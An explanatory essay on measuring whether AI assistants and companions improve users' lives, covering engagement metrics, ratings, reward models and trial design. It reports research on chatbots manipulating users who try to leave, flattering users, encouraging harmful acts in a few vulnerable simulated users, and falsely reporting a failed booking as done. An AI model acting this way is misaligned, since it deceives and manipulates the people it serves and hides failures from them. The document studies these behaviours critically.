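# Wellbeing Dashboards and Engagement Metrics: How to Judge Whether AI Assistants Improve or Harm Users' Lives

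## What is being measured, and why the choice of measure matters

Companies that run AI chatbots mostly judge them by how much people use them and how highly people rate the answers. Economists who want to know whether lives are going well compare several indicators, some that people report about themselves, such as how happy they felt yesterday, and some that an outsider could check, such as income or health. Both kinds of measurement are now relevant to chatbots, because many people bring their private lives to them. Some use an AI companion, a chatbot such as Replika or Character.ai used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. More of them use an AI assistant, a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT that also helps with tasks like work emails. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) that 27% of adult internet users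 in the United States had used one of these systems for social or personal purposes in the past six months. This is a broad count, because it includes anyone who chatted with one for amusement.

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening and gives it five stars. Her hours and her rating don't show whether the chatbot makes her life better or worse. Her use is heavy but plausible. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that the company's chief executive puts average use at 80 minutes a day, compared with 70 for Instagram.

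Hours of use and star ratings are not enough to establish whether an AI assistant has improved or harmed someone's life. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI partner. One woman had come to the chatbot after a violent relationship and at first modelled it on her ex, but later reshaped it into more of a guide. She said that she had recently contemplated suicide but now felt confident, and that she had learned to stay calm when she faced complaints at work. Another woman said her AI relationship had made her selfish and calculating. Her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse, and she was spending less time with her dog. Both women could have the same usage log and give the same five-star rating. The interviews can't establish how common each outcome is, because the participants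 were 30 volunteers from an online community for such relationships.

An engagement metric is any count of use, such as active days, messages, session length or retention (whether people come back). To see how much of a person's trouble such counts could reveal, Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, took an eight-question test for internet addiction and worked out which yes answers would leave a trace in a platform's logs. Only two clearly would: needing more and more time online, and trying to cut back and failing. Platforms have no log of people lying to family about their use or putting a job or a relationship at risk. The test requires five yeses for a diagnosis, so a company with a complete record of someone's use would still be three short.

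That exercise relied on reasoning alone and involved no users. It also predates current chatbots, whose makers have users' conversations, which reveal more than clicks. The woman may well tell the chatbot that she has lied to her husband about it. But checking for signs of harm would mean reading her messages, not just counting them, and Docherty and Biega warned that any serious attempt to model users' wellbeing would lead to this kind of invasive data collection.

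A star rating measures a user's satisfaction with an answer or a product. Wellbeing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines it, is how well a person's life is going for that person, so a chatbot's rating is at best indirect evidence of it. Users can distinguish the two. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% of those who used AI for personal purposes said they often or sometimes felt better afterwards, and 35% said their bot at times agreed with them too much. Because these figures total 112%, at least 12% must have said both.

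To learn about the woman's life, a researcher could ask her how lonely she felt this week. Her answer would be a subjective indicator, a measure that comes from people's own reports of their feelings or their lives. The OECD (2025) distinguishes three things such reports can cover: a person's verdict on her life, her feelings, and her sense that what she does has worth or purpose. Or the researcher could count her evenings with friends, or test whether her Spanish has improved. These are objective indicators, which do not rest on how she feels about her life. (Her two hours of use do not rest on her feelings either. An engagement metric is objective enough; its weakness is that nobody knows which way it points.)

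Suppose that over a year a user's life satisfaction rises from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale, while her evenings with friends fall from four a month to one. A dashboard reports the two changes separately, while a composite index combines them into one number using a stated formula. If the formula scores each measure from 0 to 1 and treats ten evenings a month as the maximum, her satisfaction score rises by 0.2 and her friendship score falls by 0.3. The index then falls by 0.05 if the two scores are weighted equally, but rises by 0.05 if satisfaction gets 70% of the weight. A compromise is to display one headline indicator prominently and keep the rest of the dashboard visible. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026), a United Nations panel, drew up a dashboard with headline indicators for whole countries, and the UN reports that views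 remain divided on whether to use no headline number, a few, or a single composite index.

### What makes a life go well

What belongs on the woman's dashboard depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually sort the answers into three families. Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so the natural measure is a question about feelings, such as one that Britain's statistics office asks: "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so they look at what people choose, or ask how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) likewise suggests that happiness questions are closer to hedonism and life-satisfaction questions are closer to the satisfaction of preferences.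 Objective list theorists think some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they meet, so they give most weight to objective indicators.

Whatever authority engagement metrics have comes from the desire account. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists began inferring preferences from choices. By that reasoning, the woman's two hours with the chatbot each night show that she prefers to spend them that way. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this kind of view by imagining a free drug that gives no pleasure but leaves anyone who takes it with a strong craving each morning, and with severe suffering if the craving goes unmet. People on the drug would satisfy a strong desire every day, and their usage figures would be very high, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has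 to start taking it. Some desire theorists answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and most people do not want a life of daily craving. Economists add a similar qualification. As Benjamin and colleagues explain, choices are good evidence of preferences when the chooser has full information, time to think and no temptation, conditions that few people meet when they open a companion app late in the evening.

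Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they believed it was real. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not only feel as if they are doing them. A companion chatbot that supplies the feeling of friendship without a friend raises the same worry, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism because of this one example. List theories can look elitist, since they allow an expert to tell a contented woman that the way she spends her evenings is bad for her. Some philosophers reply that the goods on the list count only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

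A dashboard is partly a way to measure wellbeing without resolving this disagreement. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers in The Gradient, argues that although no theory has won, most people accept that supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and good feelings make a life go better, and researchers can measure each of these imperfectly. A mixed set of indicators includes something relevant to every account of wellbeing, but it doesn't settle what to do when the indicators conflict, as the woman's do.

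### Judging and steering

Every measure so far is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. This is true even of direct questions about happiness. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a survey answer is not the same as the quality of the person's life. Companies tend to favor weaker proxies because they are easier to measure. Time on a site is simple to count, as The Gradient's essay observes, but the health of a friendship depends on much that happens outside the app, so companies measure it less and give it less weight when they design their products.

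A rough proxy for something valuable can serve well enough until people or machines work to raise it. It will then usually track the valuable thing less well, because there are ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the thing itself. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern, which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

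Suppose that long conversations tend to be useful because people stay while a chatbot is helping them. A product team that tries to lengthen conversations may make the chatbot more helpful, but it may also end up with one that makes people feel bad about leaving. Pang and colleagues interviewed a user who said her AI partner went quiet whenever she talked about going out with friends and told her it hoped she would not forget about it, which made her feel guilty. Nothing in her account suggests that the maker was trying to lengthen sessions, but session length increases whether users stay in to chat out of guilt or because they are happy to.

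It matters whether a measure is used to judge a chatbot or to steer it. Judging means measuring the chatbot's effects after the fact and drawing a conclusion, while steering means using the measure to decide how the chatbot changes. In training, a company can build a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until it scores well with that model. In product tests, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen users and keeps the one with the better figures. Managers can also steer by paying staff for growth in a particular figure. All of these put optimisation pressure on the measure, meaning that they push it upwards, some much harder than others. If users give more stars to answers that agree with them, training on stars will produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

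The star ratings might have been quite informative before anyone trained on them. Similarly, a wellbeing survey that works well as a yearly check on a product could fail as a training target. Even a survey meant only to judge a product can easily start to steer its development, because staff who know that a launch depends on the survey have a reason to raise its scores. Several measures may resist this better than one, but that depends on how informative they remain when people are trying to improve the scores.

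### Correlation, experiments and comparisons

Suppose that people who talk to chatbots for two hours a night are lonelier than people who don't. This correlation could arise because chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people seek out chatbots, or because something else, such as a divorce, causes both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies that link heavy use of AI companions to more loneliness, and research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use.

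Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because it shows which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and the direction of the relationship seemed to depend on the measure used. With a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, and the study found no significant effect of chatbot use.

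A randomised experiment deals with the problem by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what the researchers gave them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned whether each person used ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one, and what kind of topic they discussed, but not how long they talked. The trial's most quotable result, that people who spent more time each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment and accounts for how lonely people were at the start. It is also weak evidence about the woman with the two-hour habit, because participants averaged about five minutes a day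 and the heaviest user about 28.

Researchers usually report the size of a difference as an effect size in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. At the start of that trial, the average loneliness score was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. A chatbot that lowered the average to 2.07 would have an effect of 0.15 divided by 0.77, or about 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the chatbot would then be less lonely than about 58% of people without it, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. Effect sizes let readers compare studies that use different scales. They also show whether a statistically significant difference is large enough to matter, since "significant" means only that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and even a trivial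 effect can be significant in a big enough study.

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly, and so did time with other people. But the study had no group that went without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain either change.

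When researchers do include a comparison, the result depends on what they compare the chatbot with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting daily with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. One possible reason for the conflict, according to the review, is that in a trial comparing a chatbot with a human peer, the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand.

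Researchers need to choose the comparison activity carefully. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with online word games, each used for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two sites were chosen for their similar game-like interfaces, rewards and advertisements for subscriptions, so any difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to the novelty of a daily online task. But word games are the right comparison only for someone who would otherwise be playing them. For the woman, the students who texted each other are a closer comparison if her two hours replace a nightly phone call with her sister, and the YouTube comparison is more relevant if they replace television.

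## Usage and ratings: how chatbots are scored today

Each time a user opens a chatbot app, sends a message or asks for a different reply, the app logs an event with the account number and the time. Analysts use these events to count active users. An account with at least one event today is a daily active user, and an account with at least one in the past month is a monthly active user. Dividing the daily count by the monthly count gives a rough measure of how habitually people use the product. An app with 2 million daily users and 10 million monthly users has a ratio of 20%, so the average monthly user is active about six days in thirty.

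Other counts follow people over time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company behind the companion app Chai, defines day-30 retention as the share of users who come back on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. It measures session length as the average number of messages a user sends per conversation. A few very long sessions can raise this average even if most are short. For example, conversations of 4, 6 and 20 messages average 10.

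All these counts also change with school holidays, advertising and press coverage, so a rise after a redesign doesn't show that the redesign caused it. Companies therefore run randomised product tests, usually called A/B tests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft ran them for its search engine, Bing. Each user stayed on the same version throughout. Microsoft calculated a chosen measure for each user, averaged it within each group, and checked whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. It started with a small trial and then expanded it to about 10% of users, in one example for two weeks. If the new version did better, Microsoft released it to all users.

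This kind of testing is valuable because people are bad at guessing what will work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. But testing also makes the choice of measure very important, because after a few hundred tests a product consists largely of changes that raised that measure.

### Chai's longer conversations

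Chai went further and used engagement to choose individual replies. On its app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues reasoned that such a chatbot exists to entertain, and that people who enjoy themselves will talk for longer and come back. Paying reviewers to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers used users' behaviour to label the replies. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so in a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would count as successes and the last two as failures.

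This rule labels the last two replies in every conversation as failures. If the woman says goodnight because the chatbot has persuaded her to ring her sister, those replies get the same label as if they had bored her.

The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate how likely the user was to continue after any given reply. The chatbot itself was unchanged, but it now drafted four replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Chai first compared conversation length for each reward model over about twelve hours, then tested the most promising ones for thirty days with at least 10,000 new users per group. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. These gains are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have still been using the app on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that number to 130.

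One of Chai's thirty-day tests compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that increased conversation length the most had the smallest gain in retention. A request for a different reply is a mild sign of dissatisfaction, and preventing such requests seems to have retained more users than prolonging their chats did. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general point that two engagement metrics can rank models differently. Chai did not measure how its users' lives were going.

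The system was simple by current standards. It picked among drafts from a small language model, whereas the big developers use feedback to change the model itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, reports that training now often also includes synthetic examples generated from a written statement of how the model should behave, although human feedback remains central.

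### When use rises because the product got worse

In one of Microsoft's tests, a bug caused Bing to show some users very poor search results, yet the measures its executives cared about improved. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more useful beside the bad results.

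To see where the measure had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three numbers multiplied together: users, visits per user, and queries per visit. Suppose a user visits ten times a month and types two queries each time, for a total of 20. If worse results push her to 2.2 queries a visit, the total rises to 22 without benefiting her. Queries per visit should fall, provided that people are still finding their answers and haven't given up. The researchers chose visits per user as the figure to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

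Counting messages can make a chatbot seem more useful than it is. An assistant that gets a train time wrong will receive a second message asking it to check, and perhaps a third to complain. Counting visits avoids this problem for a search engine, where most visits begin with a question the user needs answered. Visits are a less reliable measure for a companion app, because someone may visit more often when the rest of her life is going badly.

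### Impulse and considered preference

People can use a product often without benefiting from it, even when the product itself isn't bad. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she might be hoping that he will take it away.

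One model describes a person using an online platform one item at a time, such as a video or a post. Her impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of her. Her considered side looks ahead, and in the model its preferences are her real ones. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time she is likely to waste there.

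The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her considered side while she is still interested.
- *W* is what she could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her considered side is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first she is getting something out of it, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second she has had enough but carries on anyway, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items. The average length of a session is the sum of the two:

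length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

She gains *v* − *W* from each item in the first phase and loses *W* on each item in the second, so her average net benefit is:

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. With nothing moreish on the platform, a user looks at 10 items and gains 10 units of benefit. If moreishness, *p*, rises to 0.8, she looks at 14 items and gains 6. At about 0.91, her use peaks at 20 items and she gains nothing. Above that, she is better off staying away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that produces the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

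If the platform instead improves its content, so that *q* rises to 0.95 while *p* stays at zero, she again looks at 20 items, but this time she gains 20. The session logs of the two platforms show the same average, so a company that wanted only its users' happiness could not tell from that average which platform it was running. The result is more troubling than a complaint about greed because it assumes the company has this goal.

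Moreish content, which makes people want to keep watching, isn't always bad in the model. If gripping videos are also somewhat more worthwhile, use and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. The model may understate harm because it assumes that users correctly foresee how much time they will waste, and so never keep using a platform that leaves them worse off on balance. Someone who misjudges her own habits could keep returning to such a platform. The model also leaves out an effect seen with addictive substances, where use changes how later use feels.

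### Whether people return to what they value

Still, the model supports the best argument for usage data, which is based on whether people return rather than how long they stay. People know things about their own lives that no company or researcher does. Someone who regrets using an app one night can choose not to open it the next, and she has many such chances over several months. If she keeps returning, and especially if she keeps paying, an outsider would need good grounds to say that the product is doing her no good. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, saying so would be a mistake, because the decision to return reflects her considered preferences.

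Economists have a stricter version of this argument, in which they measure a product's value to someone by how much that person would have to be paid to give it up. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this measure in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* with a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a time. Participants deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and the researchers compared them with people who kept their accounts.

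People who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported higher wellbeing, even though participants had asked for money to do without it, which suggests that they expected to lose something. Those who gave it up spent less time online and more with family and friends, although they also watched more television alone. Afterward, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual economic measures may overstate how much people benefit from Facebook.

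The drop in the price users demanded to stay off Facebook is a problem for the argument that people return to a product because it benefits them. These users had had years to find out what Facebook did for them, and a month without it still changed their minds. Habit is one plausible reason, since a person who opens an app every day never sees what her days would be like without it. But they still valued Facebook after the month, and people who deactivated knew less about the news, a loss that a question about mood would probably miss. They were also less politically polarised. The money people demand to quit and how they feel after quitting are both evidence of a product's value, and in this experiment the two conflicted.

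Companies can also interfere with the decision to leave. A goodbye is about the closest thing in a chat log to a record of what the user wants on reflection. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to goodbyes. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

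Together, five of the apps replied manipulatively in 374 of 1,000 cases. Some chatbots protested that the user was leaving too soon, others claimed to need the user, and a few described grabbing the user's arm. Rates ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, never replied manipulatively. That fits the idea that business aims shape how a chatbot behaves, but Flourish is only one app. The audit also can't show whether any company intended the behaviour or whether its chatbots picked it up from the stories and dialogue they were trained on.

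To measure how manipulative replies to a farewell affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies also kept people longer, but by smaller amounts. Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" message kept people chatting. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people told the chatbot off, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. In 250 of the continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

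A company might hope to catch such tricks with a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen even if it improves the main target. A natural choice would be how many people plan to quit the app. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the chatbot "grabbed" the user's arm. After "one more thing" it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral version. Participants were only imagining using the app. Even so, a team that tested for longer sessions and used intention to quit as its guardrail would probably have dropped the arm-grabbing and kept "one more thing", the hook that worked best.

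### From a thumbs-up to a trained behaviour

Ratings seem to avoid the problem of inferring what users think from what they do, since users give their opinion directly. When the woman taps the thumbs-up under a reply, the company can store her rating with the conversation that led to it. With enough of these records, it can train a reward model. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Her approval of one answer about her husband can therefore slightly change the answers other users get about their own husbands.

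Most ratings contain little information. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings it received were the maximum of four stars. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to favor four-star replies, conversations became only about 1% longer, which could easily have been chance. A model trained to favor replies with at least three stars, and so to avoid the rare bad ratings, lengthened conversations by almost 10%. This suggests that low ratings were more useful for training than high ones.

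In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study what a chatbot might learn from ratings under heavy optimisation pressure. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, without using a separate reward model. The new version talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

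Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation the researchers tried. In therapy-style chats, where the simulated users liked being told to give in to temptation, the chatbot came to encourage drug use and violence. When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views, however extreme. It also learned to play down the dangers when users were considering something harmful.

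Few real people may reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users responding that way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation and encouraged their destructive plans. It gave the other 98% sensible advice, so they would have seen nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the difference.

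Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely changed the model's behaviour in the therapy chats, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give its developer false confidence. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings, but no version of the filter worked reliably.

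These experiments show what the method can produce, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their set-ups unrealistic. The models were small, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Commercial developers also mix users' ratings with many other signals. The finding about the 2% is the hardest to dismiss, because it requires only that a few users have bad judgement and that the chatbot can identify them.

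### What users rate highly

Real users reward some answers that may be bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested how readily 11 AI models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

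The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read an AI reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the other, each participant described a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat that person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

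| Compared with the critical AI, people with the flattering AI... | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| rated its answers as better | +9% | +9% |
| were more likely to say they would use it again | +13% | +13% |
| were more convinced that they had been right | +62% | +25% |
| were less willing to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

The first two rows are the kind of thing a company measures, and the flattering chatbot does better on both. The last two concern the user's relationship with someone else, which does not appear in product logs. Participants also had trouble seeing the problem, and described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

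The comparison exaggerates the trade-off developers face, because the alternative to the flattering chatbot was one instructed to disapprove. A chatbot that asked how the other person might have felt could be both popular and useful. It's also unclear that everyone in the second experiment should have apologised, since their conflicts were ambiguous, no outsider had judged them, and some participants may well have been in the right. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows which participants later made up with the other person. The experiments do show that taking the user's side is enough to raise both ratings and the stated wish to return, whether or not the user deserves the support.

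Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They studied what they call disempowerment, meaning conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations without showing the researchers the text. The most common severe type, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

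The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so differences in how much people enjoy talking about each subject don't fully explain it.

The most informative cases are those in which harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had apparently come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed, and had acted on it. They too gave more thumbs-up than average. Others had sent a message Claude had drafted and then come back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their ratings were well below average. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users have already noticed, but someone who has been misled has no reason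 to complain.

These findings call for caution because only a self-selected minority of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, each rating covers a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. In most cases, the classifier also measured a risk of harm rather than actual harm, and some of the people who happily accepted a ready-made message were presumably right to be glad of the help.

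Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to pick the best. Chai uses the same technique with fewer drafts. The reward model had been trained on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and the replies it picked were about as disempowering as the average draft. So a preference in users' ratings doesn't have to end up in the chatbot, because the developer decides what else to train the reward model on. But this reward model would not have corrected a chatbot that already tended to take over people's decisions.

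### What companies say they optimise

At least one large developer now says publicly that it does not want to maximise attention. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

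But OpenAI also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Kohavi and colleagues chose the same measure for Bing. It is better than session length, but it still has the weakness that the Facebook experiment exposed. The woman returns every evening, and by OpenAI's reasoning each visit is evidence that the chatbot is useful, whether she comes for help with a job application or because she has stopped calling her friends. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer this reading, since it expects people who benefit to keep subscribing.

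OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it finds out whether someone has done what she came for, which is much harder to judge when she wanted to feel less alone than when she wanted a spreadsheet formula. It did say that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also said that it had changed how it uses feedback after withdrawing an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT earlier that year. But a statement of aims is weak evidence of what a company does. Stronger evidence would be the list of measures that OpenAI uses to decide its product tests, and examples of changes it rejected even though they raised engagement.

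### Agents that work unattended

Time spent means even less when an agent works without the user present. OpenAI noted in its statement that an agent can book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox without anyone having the app open, and personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse take this further. If an agent checks a user's email at six every morning while she sleeps, the company has to decide whether she is a daily active user. Counting the agent's activity would record her as active every day, even if she hadn't thought about the product for weeks.

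Counting tasks is the obvious replacement, but it can fail the same way Bing's query count did. An agent that books the wrong flight creates two more tasks, canceling that flight and booking the right one. A company would need to count only the tasks that don't have to be undone or redone.

Ratings have a different problem, because the user judges the chatbot's report of the work without having seen the work. In one case studied by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so in training it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered out the lies, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder to detect, and a user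 who changed her mind would never discover the error.

Agents are in one respect easier to judge than companions. A flight booking leaves a record with the airline, so a company can check it without asking the customer how she feels. Messages to other people are harder to judge. The Claude users who regretted sending a drafted message could at least read it first, and an agent that sends messages by itself may remove that chance. A finished task also doesn't always benefit the person who delegated it. If a woman's agent answers her sister's messages promptly and in the right tone, the log will show a completed task even though the sisters have talked to each other a little less.

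## How people answer questions about their happiness

A company that cannot tell from its logs how a user's life is going can ask the user. The usual question is some version of "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Most people answer this demanding question within seconds. *The econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2024) breaks the task into four steps. People decide what matters to them, such as work, family and health. They gather evidence about each, including how they have felt lately and what has happened to them. They then weigh these things against one another and turn the result into a number.

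Someone rating her happiness has to recall how her life is going, weigh what she recalls, and pick a number, and each step can go wrong. She may leave out her sister because they haven't spoken this week, or remember only the worst part of a mixed month. She may give a bad day at work more weight than she would on reflection. And two people whose lives are going equally well may pick different numbers.

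People may also answer without reviewing each area of their lives. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* describes people as drawing on how well they feel most of the time and whether life brings them what they want. For someone who answers this way, it should matter less which area she happens to think of first.

### Choosing a number

Barrington-Leigh looked at the answers of 93,043 Canadians aged 25 or over. Among the most educated, the answers formed a single peak around 8, with a slight bump at 0. Among the least educated, there were extra peaks at 0, 5 and 10, probably because some people who find numbers difficult use only the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Among fifteen-year-olds in 72 countries, weaker maths students also chose 0, 5 and 10 more often.

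Suppose a chatbot user rounds her answer to the nearest of those three numbers. If her life gets slightly worse, from an 8 to a 7, her answer drops from 10 to 5. If it then gets much worse, from a 7 to a 3, she still answers 5.

Because some people round their answers, those who answer 9 could on average be happier than those who answer 10. A person who would otherwise say 8 may round up to 10, while a happier person who uses every number says 9. Barrington-Leigh cites an earlier study in which people who rated their lives 10 out of 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who rated them 9.

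To correct for this, Barrington-Leigh's model treats the population as a mixture of people who use the whole scale and people who use three points of it. If *h* is the chance that a person uses the whole scale, the chance that she gives the answer *k* is:

P(*k*) = *h* × P(*k* if she uses all eleven numbers) + (1 − *h*) × P(*k* if she uses three)

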